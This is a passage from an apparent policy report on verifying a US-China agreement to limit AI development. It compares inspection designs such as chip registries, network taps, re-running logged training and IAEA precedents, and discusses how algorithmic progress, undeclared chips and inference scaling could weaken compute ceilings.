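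Mahley also thought the visits would expose too much. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Companies worried about even ordinary-looking details, since a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and its layout could reveal how it produced efficiently. The draft let companies conceal such details from inspectors, but Mahley expected frequent concealment to raise suspicion. He claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide reliable information, and that "trying to do more would simply raise the risk".

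Those objections are the two halves of Coe and Vaynman's argument, but Mahley had others. Some governments wanted the protocol to weaken export controls, and he thought the Senate was unlikely to approve the text. Most other governments had reached the opposite conclusion about the same inspections. In *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims count over 50 of about 55 negotiating states in favour of using the draft as the basis for a final agreement. They call the American decision a "huge mistake" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001).

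The trade-off gave the United States a serious reason to refuse the draft, but a different American government might have accepted it. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Even if the United States had signed, Mahley's first complaint would still have mattered. A similar inspectorate for AI could exist and still fail the four-part test, because it would be unlikely to find a serious violation.

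Harack and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention survived without inspectors partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They expect governments to demand much stronger checks on AI if those governments believe a hidden project could change the balance of power. That makes a ban based on trust less likely for AI than it was for biological weapons. Even where AI and biological weapons overlap, Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement "disconnected from reality".

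### What an AI inspector could learn

A data centre contains several kinds of secret that a missile factory does not. The most obvious are model weights, the numbers that training produces. A rival who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. The algorithms used in training are harder to protect from a human inspector, who could remember a good idea after leaving. The same building may also process records for hospitals and banks, which have no part in the treaty but would want their data kept private.

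Military work is the most sensitive. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for some of their most secret tasks. An inspector might want to check that every chip is in its declared place, but an army that depended on those chips would not want a rival to learn where to attack them. A chip count could also embarrass a government that has exaggerated its progress in AI, a possible modern equivalent of Britain's empty cupboard.

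China and the United States each have a reason to refuse inspection, and it isn't obvious which would lose more from it. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm secretive states more, particularly where the government or the armed forces run the sites, which suggests China. But the United States leads in AI, so its companies probably have more technical secrets worth stealing.

A short lead in AI could also be very valuable, which would make cheating more tempting. If a model can help build its successor, a developer that gets a few months ahead might keep widening its lead. In the earlier example, successful cheating was worth 30 and inspectors needed a 67% chance of catching it. If it were worth 100, they would need a 90% chance, and if it were worth 1,000, they would need 99%. Nobody knows which of these values is closest to the truth for AI. If a lead brings only a few months of better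 products, even 30 could be too high.

The faster a state could violate an agreement, the more often inspectors would also have to visit. Harack and colleagues borrow the nuclear idea of break-out time, which is roughly how long a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to. For AI, the equivalent is the time needed to train a forbidden model. Suppose inspectors arrive at random and always recognise an illegal run. If they visit a site once a year on average, they have a 24% chance of arriving during a 100-day run. To raise that chance to 67%, they would need to visit about every three months. If better algorithms shortened the run to 50 days, they would need to visit about every six weeks to have the same chance. A permanent monitor could replace the visits, but the host would have to accept a rival's equipment in the building all year.

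The terms of the treaty could make this easier. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters much less when the other side has a hundred. Similarly, a ceiling that let both countries keep very capable models would make a slightly larger secret model less decisive. A complete ban on superintelligence would need closer inspection because even one violation could be disastrous.

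Fear of AI could also make inspections more acceptable. If restraint were worth 15 instead of 10 in the example, inspectors would need only a 50% chance of catching a cheat, and each state could tolerate exposing secrets worth up to 15. Scheduled visits would then be just enough, even where work on the weapon was mixed with other work. Governments that thought an AI race might end badly for the winner would have less reason to cheat.

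### Checking a computation without seeing it

The best objection to this argument is that inspectors may not need to see secrets to verify an AI agreement. Software can examine private data and release only a yes or no, whereas a person who inspects a missile factory remembers what was inside. Harack describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its own data and prove the result to another without showing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which both sides kept their information private.

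If such methods worked well enough, they would remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman's model would then predict an agreement whenever both sides valued restraint, however tempting it was to cheat. The case for Vaynman and Volpe's forecast would also be much weaker, because it assumes that inspectors need access to the inner workings of AI systems. Harack and colleagues think acceptable compromises are likely for most of the agreements they studied, though probably not for detailed rules on AI in weapons.

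The methods would have to withstand attack by the American and Chinese intelligence services. Harack doubts that current commercial versions would, since companies designed them to protect business data. He suggests stronger equipment and a secure data centre that both countries oversee. An older, similar remedy is an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but a rival can infiltrate it, as Iraq's experience shows. Code is easier to examine than an inspector's loyalties, but both governments would still need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the machines running it.

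China and the United States would also each have to trust chips that the other might have designed and that could contain hidden functions. Both would need their own experts to take samples apart, and the manufacturers would have to let them. That could expose trade secrets about the chips even if it revealed nothing about the models.

The check would also have to cover all the chips that matter. Software can prove what a declared chip has done, but it can't find chips that a government hasn't declared. People would still have to search for hidden data centres, and if a suspicious building turned out to be a military base, they could see and remember what was inside.

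## How inspectors could check the use of AI chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and chips to build an AI model. Harack and colleagues favour checks on chips because chips have to be made, shipped, powered and cooled, while data and algorithms can be copied onto a small drive. Another reason is that AI runs far better on specialised hardware. If inspectors can account for nearly all the chips and show that those chips are being used for permitted work, little hardware is left for a forbidden project.

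### A short list of chip makers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies made AI chips in 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants could run the process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominated the supply of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

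Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory and track them to a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and they think tracking chips from the factory would work better than searching for secret data centres. They compare the care this requires to the care taken with nuclear material, because a lost chip looks much like any other computer part.

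The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own and would not accept as a party to an agreement. Nuclear inspections are a precedent for inspecting the factories anyway. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's civilian nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States.

China also makes AI chips, so inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. China's output has been a small part of the world total, since only about 10% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including imports. But Huawei's site at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, is far too large for a treaty to ignore. Watching Chinese factories will matter more if American export rules push China to make more of its own chips.

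### Declaring and counting the chips

Each government would begin by declaring its AI chips. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), included in a paper by Scher and colleagues, would give governments 120 days to list every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The list would include locations and serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could remove working chips from it by reporting them as scrap.

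To check the declaration, inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose that 1% of the declared chips are missing. Each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in its place, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one gap is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, uses the same formula and points out that the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the amount of hardware. But smaller gaps are much harder to find. If 0.1% of the chips are missing, inspectors who make 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding a gap, and they need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

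The smallest gap that matters depends on the treaty's ceiling for training runs. The next table assumes that a country declares a million H100s, a secret run lasts 100 days, and each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues call that speed realistic but optimistic.

| Ceiling on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Share of a million chips | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
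|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 117 | 0.012% | About 25,600 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,170 | 0.12% | About 2,560 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,700 | 1.2% | About 255 |

Three hundred checks would therefore be enough for a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need about a hundred times as many checks, or roughly 30,000. That would be a lot of work, but possible for a permanent inspectorate.

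The calculation covers only chips on the list, so a government that left 10,000 smuggled chips off it would pass every check. Inspectors must also be able to choose from the whole country's list, because 300 checks in one building give no information about chips in other buildings. They must reach each chosen chip before anyone can bring in a substitute, and the serial numbers must be hard to forge. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips had been used for.

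Cameras and guarded gates could show whether anyone moved chips between visits. The cameras would point at racks and cables, so they would reveal the site's layout but little about the work done there. Tamper-evident seals would show whether anyone had opened a server.

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a government that extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. H100s already contain such a key, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from the best state hackers.

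### Finding out what the chips are doing

The crudest way to rule out a forbidden training run is to cut power to the chips. Inspectors can already check that the power is off, but a shutdown would also stop hospitals and businesses from using AI. Inspectors could instead read all the code that runs on the chips, which also needs no new technology but would expose almost everything the owner wants to protect. Most research looks for methods that would allow legitimate uses to continue while exposing less.

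Power use and network traffic only roughly indicate the type of work. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training by making it about 20% less efficient, a loss it could easily tolerate. They suggest that an inspector read the code once, during an approved job, while recording the site's power use. Later inspectors would compare new power readings with that record and ask to see the code again only if they didn't match.

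A treaty could also limit the connections between chips. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's internal numbers. A finished model can run on a much smaller group, which sends out little more than text. The treaty could divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast cables inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code. The cables between groups might be too slow for models that produce images or video, and better methods of training across slow connections would weaken the limit.

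How well connection limits work also depends on the ceiling. At the speed assumed in the table, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 91 days without sending anything outside the group, but would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶. Limiting connections outside groups of this size could therefore enforce a high ceiling, but not the lower one in MIRI's draft.

Inspectors would learn more by repeating some of the work. The operator would keep a log of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors would choose a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. This would take a small fraction of the original computation. A match would show that the declared run had happened, and could also confirm what data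 the developer had used. The repeat would have to take place in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak, and no such data centre exists.

Rounding makes it hard to match results exactly. A computer that keeps only three digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in varying order, so two runs of the same calculation can give slightly different results, and a cheat could blame a real discrepancy on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict this rounding and reproduce it exactly. This removes a serious objection, but the demonstration only involved running a small finished model, Qwen3 4B, which is simpler than training one. The software is also not yet built for speed.

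*Verde* (2025) describes a protocol for settling disputes about a calculation. If two computers produce different results for the same training run, the protocol finds the first step where they differ, and then the single operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Under a treaty, the two governments could each supply one of the computers.

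Even after all these checks, some chip time would remain unexplained, and the operator would have to show that it was too little for a forbidden run. Ten thousand chips provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.2% of the total, so the operator would have to account for nearly 99% of the time to rule out such a run. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a government could claim that a third of the operations were repetition while using some of them for something else.

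Special hardware could continuously check how AI chips are used. One design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip and seals both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory, or block connections to chips outside an approved group. An international body could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. But both governments would have to believe that nobody had built a hidden weakness into the box.

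### Fitting monitors to existing data centres

Cankaya's design avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. It is meant for data centres that already exist, and works like this:

1. Devices on the cables, called network taps, copy everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
2. The taps turn the data into hashes, short codes that change completely if anyone alters the data. The foreign government receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
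3. The foreign government later picks some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed room in its own building.
4. Three sets of computers in the room, one from each government and one from a third party, repeat the work and check it against the rules.
5. A short result leaves the room only if all three agree.

The operator can't invent a record afterwards, because the hashes fix its contents before anyone knows which part the inspectors will choose. A hidden project also has to get its results out of the building, and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses this fact in a similar scheme. The more accurately a permitted calculation predicts the servers' output, the less other information can be hidden in it.

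Each government relies on its own computers to catch the other's lies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the taps. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones that do no computing, such as a splitter made by fusing glass fibres, which an expert can examine under a microscope.

Much of the basic equipment is already in use. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has tested whether a complete system can meet these targets.

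Several parts of the system don't exist yet. The taps need a filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic, and nobody has built one in the fixed circuits that a treaty would probably require. Researchers also don't know exactly what traffic flows in and out of an AI data centre, and the cost estimate depends on it. Training is harder to monitor than everyday use because the chips exchange much more data. The taps would have to surround the entire cluster used for a training run or sample very fast internal connections, which is a significant weakness for a treaty meant mainly to limit training.

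The engineering company Amodo Design is testing some of the components. In an early experiment, it worked on wiping a machine's memory by filling it with random data, which would prove that the memory had no room left for a secret program. In another demonstration, an inspector built on the AI model Claude used readings such as power and temperature to tell training from ordinary use. Neither is close to a test against a government trying to cheat. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the proposal, quotes Cankaya's own warning that "many pieces still need extensive work".

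Cankaya hopes to eventually replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In one test, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion internal numbers. That is slow, but the method is usable if inspectors check only a random sample of requests. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many chips.

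Inspectors could not tell from a failed check alone whether someone had cheated or a fault had occurred, such as a cosmic ray changing a number in a computer's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if the two governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing every mismatch as a fault would let cheating go unpunished. The governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches and how much more the operator must reveal at each stage.

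### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Some agreements might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it. A government could then submit a weak model for testing and secretly use a stronger one. Inspectors could prevent this by comparing a hash of the tested model with a hash of the model in use. Both models would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and that even the chip's owner is not supposed to see inside.

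Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. Scher and Thiergart consider the basic problem nearly solved in theory, but they doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined state. The check reveals almost nothing about the model, but matching hashes prove only that the two models are identical. Experts are still learning how to test for dangerous abilities, so a government could comply fully and still use a model whose dangers the test had missed. Any change to the model alters the hash, so the two sides would also have to decide which updates need a new test.

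### Four designs and their timetables

Scher and Thiergart wrote a catalogue of methods rather than a single plan. They assume a government might spend billions of dollars to evade inspections, and they want checks that make a forbidden run take at least a hundred times as long. The table gives their November 2024 estimates of the research time for the main methods.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | Research needed |
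|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Sampled chips are where the owner declared them | Layout and size of the site | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring gates | Nobody has removed chips unnoticed | Movements of equipment | Under 2 years |
| Timing signals | A chip's rough location | Little else | 2–4 years |
| Comparing power use with approved work | The work looks like what inspectors saw before | Some code, for a short time | Under 2 years |
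| Limiting connections | Separate groups cannot efficiently train one model | Almost nothing about the work | Under 1 year |
| Re-running logged work | The declared work took place | In principle, only yes or no | 1–5 years |
| Secure hardware beside the chips | Compliance with whatever rule it enforces | In principle, only yes or no | 2–5 years |

The methods that could be used soonest generally rely on people entering the building, and those that protect secrets best still need years of work. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they granted enough access, although they also say that the vast majority of the methods in their report aren't ready. These findings are compatible because an inspector with a list and a right of entry can do a lot without advanced equipment.

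Harack and colleagues wanted a system that would work in bad conditions. As well as split training runs and secret military uses of AI, they allow for rapid improvements in algorithms and for a treaty that has to cover even the secret uses. They have three main findings:

- Governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology. Rules for data centres would need simple monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre for private calculations.
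- Detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify, for political as well as technical reasons.
- Research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to each side's security.

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the four designs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Horinger site could exceed in about three and a half hours. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and give written approval for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored groups of chips is consistent with these thresholds, since 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

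The draft relies on inspectors being on site from the start and adds better technology later. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner has to switch those chips off. This makes the draft technically easier to start than the others, but much more expensive for the countries involved. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring hardware to take another two to five years. They took that estimate from a report more than a year old and kept it because they knew of no significant progress since.

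| Design | Main method | Time needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | A choice of methods, with more access where technology is lacking | From under 1 year to 5 years | Existing practice and earlier research |
| Harack and colleagues | Monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre | "A few years", or five years of serious effort | Analysis of existing technology |
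| Cankaya | Network taps and random re-running | Weeks or months to install, with research still to finish | Tests of separate parts |
| Scher and colleagues | On-site inspectors, then secure hardware | 120 days to gather chips, 2–5 years for the hardware | Arms control precedents |

According to all four designs, governments could eventually check what happens in data centres. But three of the designs come from MIRI, and Aaron Scher, who worked on two of those, also contributed to the Oxford report, along with many others. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if four separate teams had reached it. All four also recommend that governments invest in verification, and people who want a project to go ahead tend to underestimate how long it will take.

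The estimates count from the start of serious work. If that work began in early 2027, the Oxford report's five years would end in early 2032, and re-running would be ready between 2028 and 2032. A treaty in force by the end of 2030 would probably have to rely on inspectors, cameras and limits on connections, with re-running as a possible addition. The timetable is much less of an obstacle for 2040, since even a project that started in 2030 and took twice as long as planned could finish by then.

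### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Supporters of an AI agreement often cite the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures showing that it uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Some of its tools would work better for AI than others.

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | How well it would work |
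|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Register of chips | Better, because chips have serial numbers and inspectors can count them exactly |
| Seals | Seals on servers and cables | Well against tampering, but they can't show what a chip computes |
| Cameras | Cameras on racks and gates | Well for movement, but not for use |
| Radiation sensors | Power and network monitors | Poorly, because permitted work can look the same |
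| Swabs for traces of uranium | None | Not at all, because a computation leaves no residue |
| Visits and interviews | Visits and interviews | Fairly well, if inspectors understand the software |

Nuclear inspection methods could handle most of the counting of AI chips, but they would help much less with checking how the chips are used. To make a nuclear bomb, a state has to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and inspectors can look for the physical changes. A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run, which it can carry out in its declared rack with its seal intact and a camera pointing at it.

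Sealing individual servers would also take more seals than nuclear inspections do. A data centre with 100,000 chips might hold 12,500 servers with eight chips each. Sealing every server there would need more than half as many seals as the IAEA has at nuclear facilities worldwide. Inspectors would probably seal whole rooms instead, but would then have to break the seals whenever a technician replaced a part.

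The closest nuclear precedent for checking secret computations is research on warheads. American laboratories built systems that measure a warhead's radiation, analyse it behind a barrier and show the inspector only whether the warhead passed. Cankaya's sealed room uses the same idea. But according to Cankaya, after three decades of research, electronics that both sides could trust can still do only extremely simple tasks. Re-running part of an AI model is complex, so Cankaya's design gives each government its own computers.

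The IAEA also advises designers of nuclear plants on making the plants easier to inspect. Governments could make data centres easier to inspect before agreeing on any treaty, for example by requiring operators to leave space for network taps and keep AI chips apart from other computers. New sites take two years or less to build, so rules adopted in 2027 could cover much of the hardware in use by 2030.

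The IAEA is a weaker precedent politically because its inspections aren't compulsory for the United States or China, the two countries where an AI inspectorate would have to start.

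## What chip inspection would miss

Chip inspections could work as designed and still fail to reveal a dangerous AI project. The designs assume that a dangerous model needs a large training run, that inspectors can find nearly all the chips, that training is the stage to control, and that governments have time to build the system before they need it. All four assumptions are at least partly true today, but better algorithms make them less reliable every year.

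### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g each year, a run that takes C today will take C ÷ gᵗ after t years. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If g is 3, the same ability will need only about 10²² FLOP in four years:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁴ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

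If g is 6, it will need less than 10²¹:

10²⁴ ÷ 6⁴ = 10²⁴ ÷ 1,296 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are higher and very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single score for ability. The group, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, then separated the effect of extra computation from the effect of better methods:

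A = k × ln(F) + b

A is a model's ability score, F is its training computation, k is how much ability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta had trained Llama models of several sizes with the same methods, which let the group estimate k at about 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

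The result depends heavily on k. One generation of Llama models gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no fall, to 50. Following the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate to 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure. For each level of ability, its author fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less computation than any before them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The author expected it to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold. This method measures the fall in computation needed to reproduce an ability that someone has already achieved,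 as many secret projects would be trying to do.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but acknowledges that the guess might change from day to day. The next table applies the different rates to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and ignores memory limits.

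| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after four years | Time on a single H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²² | 143 days |
| 6-fold | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 9 days |
| 10-fold | 10²⁰ | 28 hours |
| 20-fold | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 hours |
| 60-fold | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ | 77 seconds |

It seems unlikely that one chip will soon do in 77 seconds what now takes a large cluster. The highest rates probably reflect a short burst of progress, or developers tuning their models to the tests, so they are a poor basis for projecting four years ahead. But even the threefold rate would make a fixed ceiling out of date within a few years.

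A treaty might also slow the fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. According to Epoch AI, some innovations save more computation in larger runs. In one set of experiments, moving from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 in very small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. If much of the measured progress came from training at ever larger scales, a ceiling on scale would slow improvements in algorithms too. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the rest, including data produced by stronger models. A ceiling would do less to slow improvements in data, because developers could keep using existing strong models to produce it.

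If inspectors can check a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, they can probably check the same limit in 2035, because algorithmic progress doesn't itself make the limit harder to verify. But that progress might by then let developers build a dangerous model well below the limit, in which case the treaty would still pass the four-part test but prevent very little.

The designers propose to deal with this by lowering the ceiling over time and restricting research that would make it obsolete, but they disagree about where the ceiling should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a ceiling. Those ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Progress would close that thousandfold gap in about six years at the threefold rate and four at the sixfold rate.

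Each time the ceiling is lowered, more companies and universities come under inspection, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would matter too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but support it because a limit on computation alone would let AI abilities keep rising through better algorithms, sometimes without warning. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year.

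Smaller runs would also let more countries train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Monitoring equipment records only what happens where it is installed. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the network taps, exclude undeclared hardware from their work. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals focus more on supervising declared sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a treaty to fail as ceilings drop.

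Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for existing chips from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably doing ordinary work for owners who never announced a purchase. But if each is about as fast as an H100, just over 1% of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

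Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only about 15% of the chips, though it isn't meant to cover smaller sites.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace because they are missing from the usual records, and the estimates for China vary widely. China's own production adds to the uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced AI chips infeasible for now, because such factories are too large and complex. The past output of known factories is a greater difficulty. Inspectors could watch these factories from the day a treaty began, but for earlier years they would depend on records kept by the companies and the government they were checking.

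In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expect a treaty. He works at MIRI and favours early action, but the incentive is clear. Arms control has usually needed long public negotiations, which would give both countries years to build up a stockpile.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a single test in which software searched satellite images for data centres and missed only four, all smaller than 10 megawatts. The test used public information, so intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the sites. Where a government is actively concealing its hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult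 to conceal.

A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 28 hours to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help substantially in verifying a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP or above, but very little in verifying the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft.

Supporters of inspection reply that investigators would combine several sources:

- **Power use.** A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts there were 10,000 to 30,000. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the electricity records would come from utilities in the country under inspection.
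- **Purchase records.** Sales, shipping and bank records can lead from a chip maker to a buyer, but they work badly for smuggled chips.
- **Intelligence and whistleblowers.** Engineers, builders and officials all know something about a large project, and any of them might report it.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden site when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is then about 87% if 200 people know (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and 18% if 20 people know. MIRI calls whistleblower protection an easy first step because it needs no new technology. Such protection would do less for someone inside a secret military programme, who would risk prison in either country.

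The search would be easier if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, because they would then need to find only older chips, which would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, whatever their share. That is right for a ban on dangerous models, since one hidden run would be enough to defeat it. Under an agreement that only monitored development, a rival's small, ageing secret stock would matter much less.

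### What a limit on training leaves out

Developers now do a lot of work on a model after its initial training run, such as teaching it to reason through a problem in steps, so a ceiling on that run alone doesn't fully limit the model's abilities. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that on some tests, reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much computation. MIRI's draft has a separate, lower ceiling for this later training. Nobody can say with much confidence where to set it, because companies publish too little about how much computation the later stages use.

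Users can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could "derail" regulation based on training computation. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote his analysis on a MIRI fellowship, tested the idea with published results. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP had to produce 1.6 million tokens (the pieces of words that models write in) to score 70% on a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Using a tenth of the training computation therefore meant producing about 14 times as many tokens each time the model was used. His own summary gives a factor of about 25, which doesn't match those token counts.

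Either way, running a model longer to make up for less training is expensive, and it only helps up to a point. In every period he examined, scores eventually stopped improving, and models with more training did better at any given length of answer. This is fairly good evidence that longer running alone can't make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations as good as one trained with 10²⁷. A ceiling on training would still need some margin, since a government with a few very valuable problems might be willing to pay 25 times as much for each answer.

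Ord's other concern, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could run a model for a long time to produce high-quality answers, train a better model of the same size on them, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence that companies are doing this in a continuous loop, but the necessary conditions are in place. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. A treaty could count the computation used to produce training data towards the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to find out why a model had written millions of answers, not just how many. Cankaya expects total FLOP to be too coarse a measure to catch covert development, so his design tries to record each piece of work separately.

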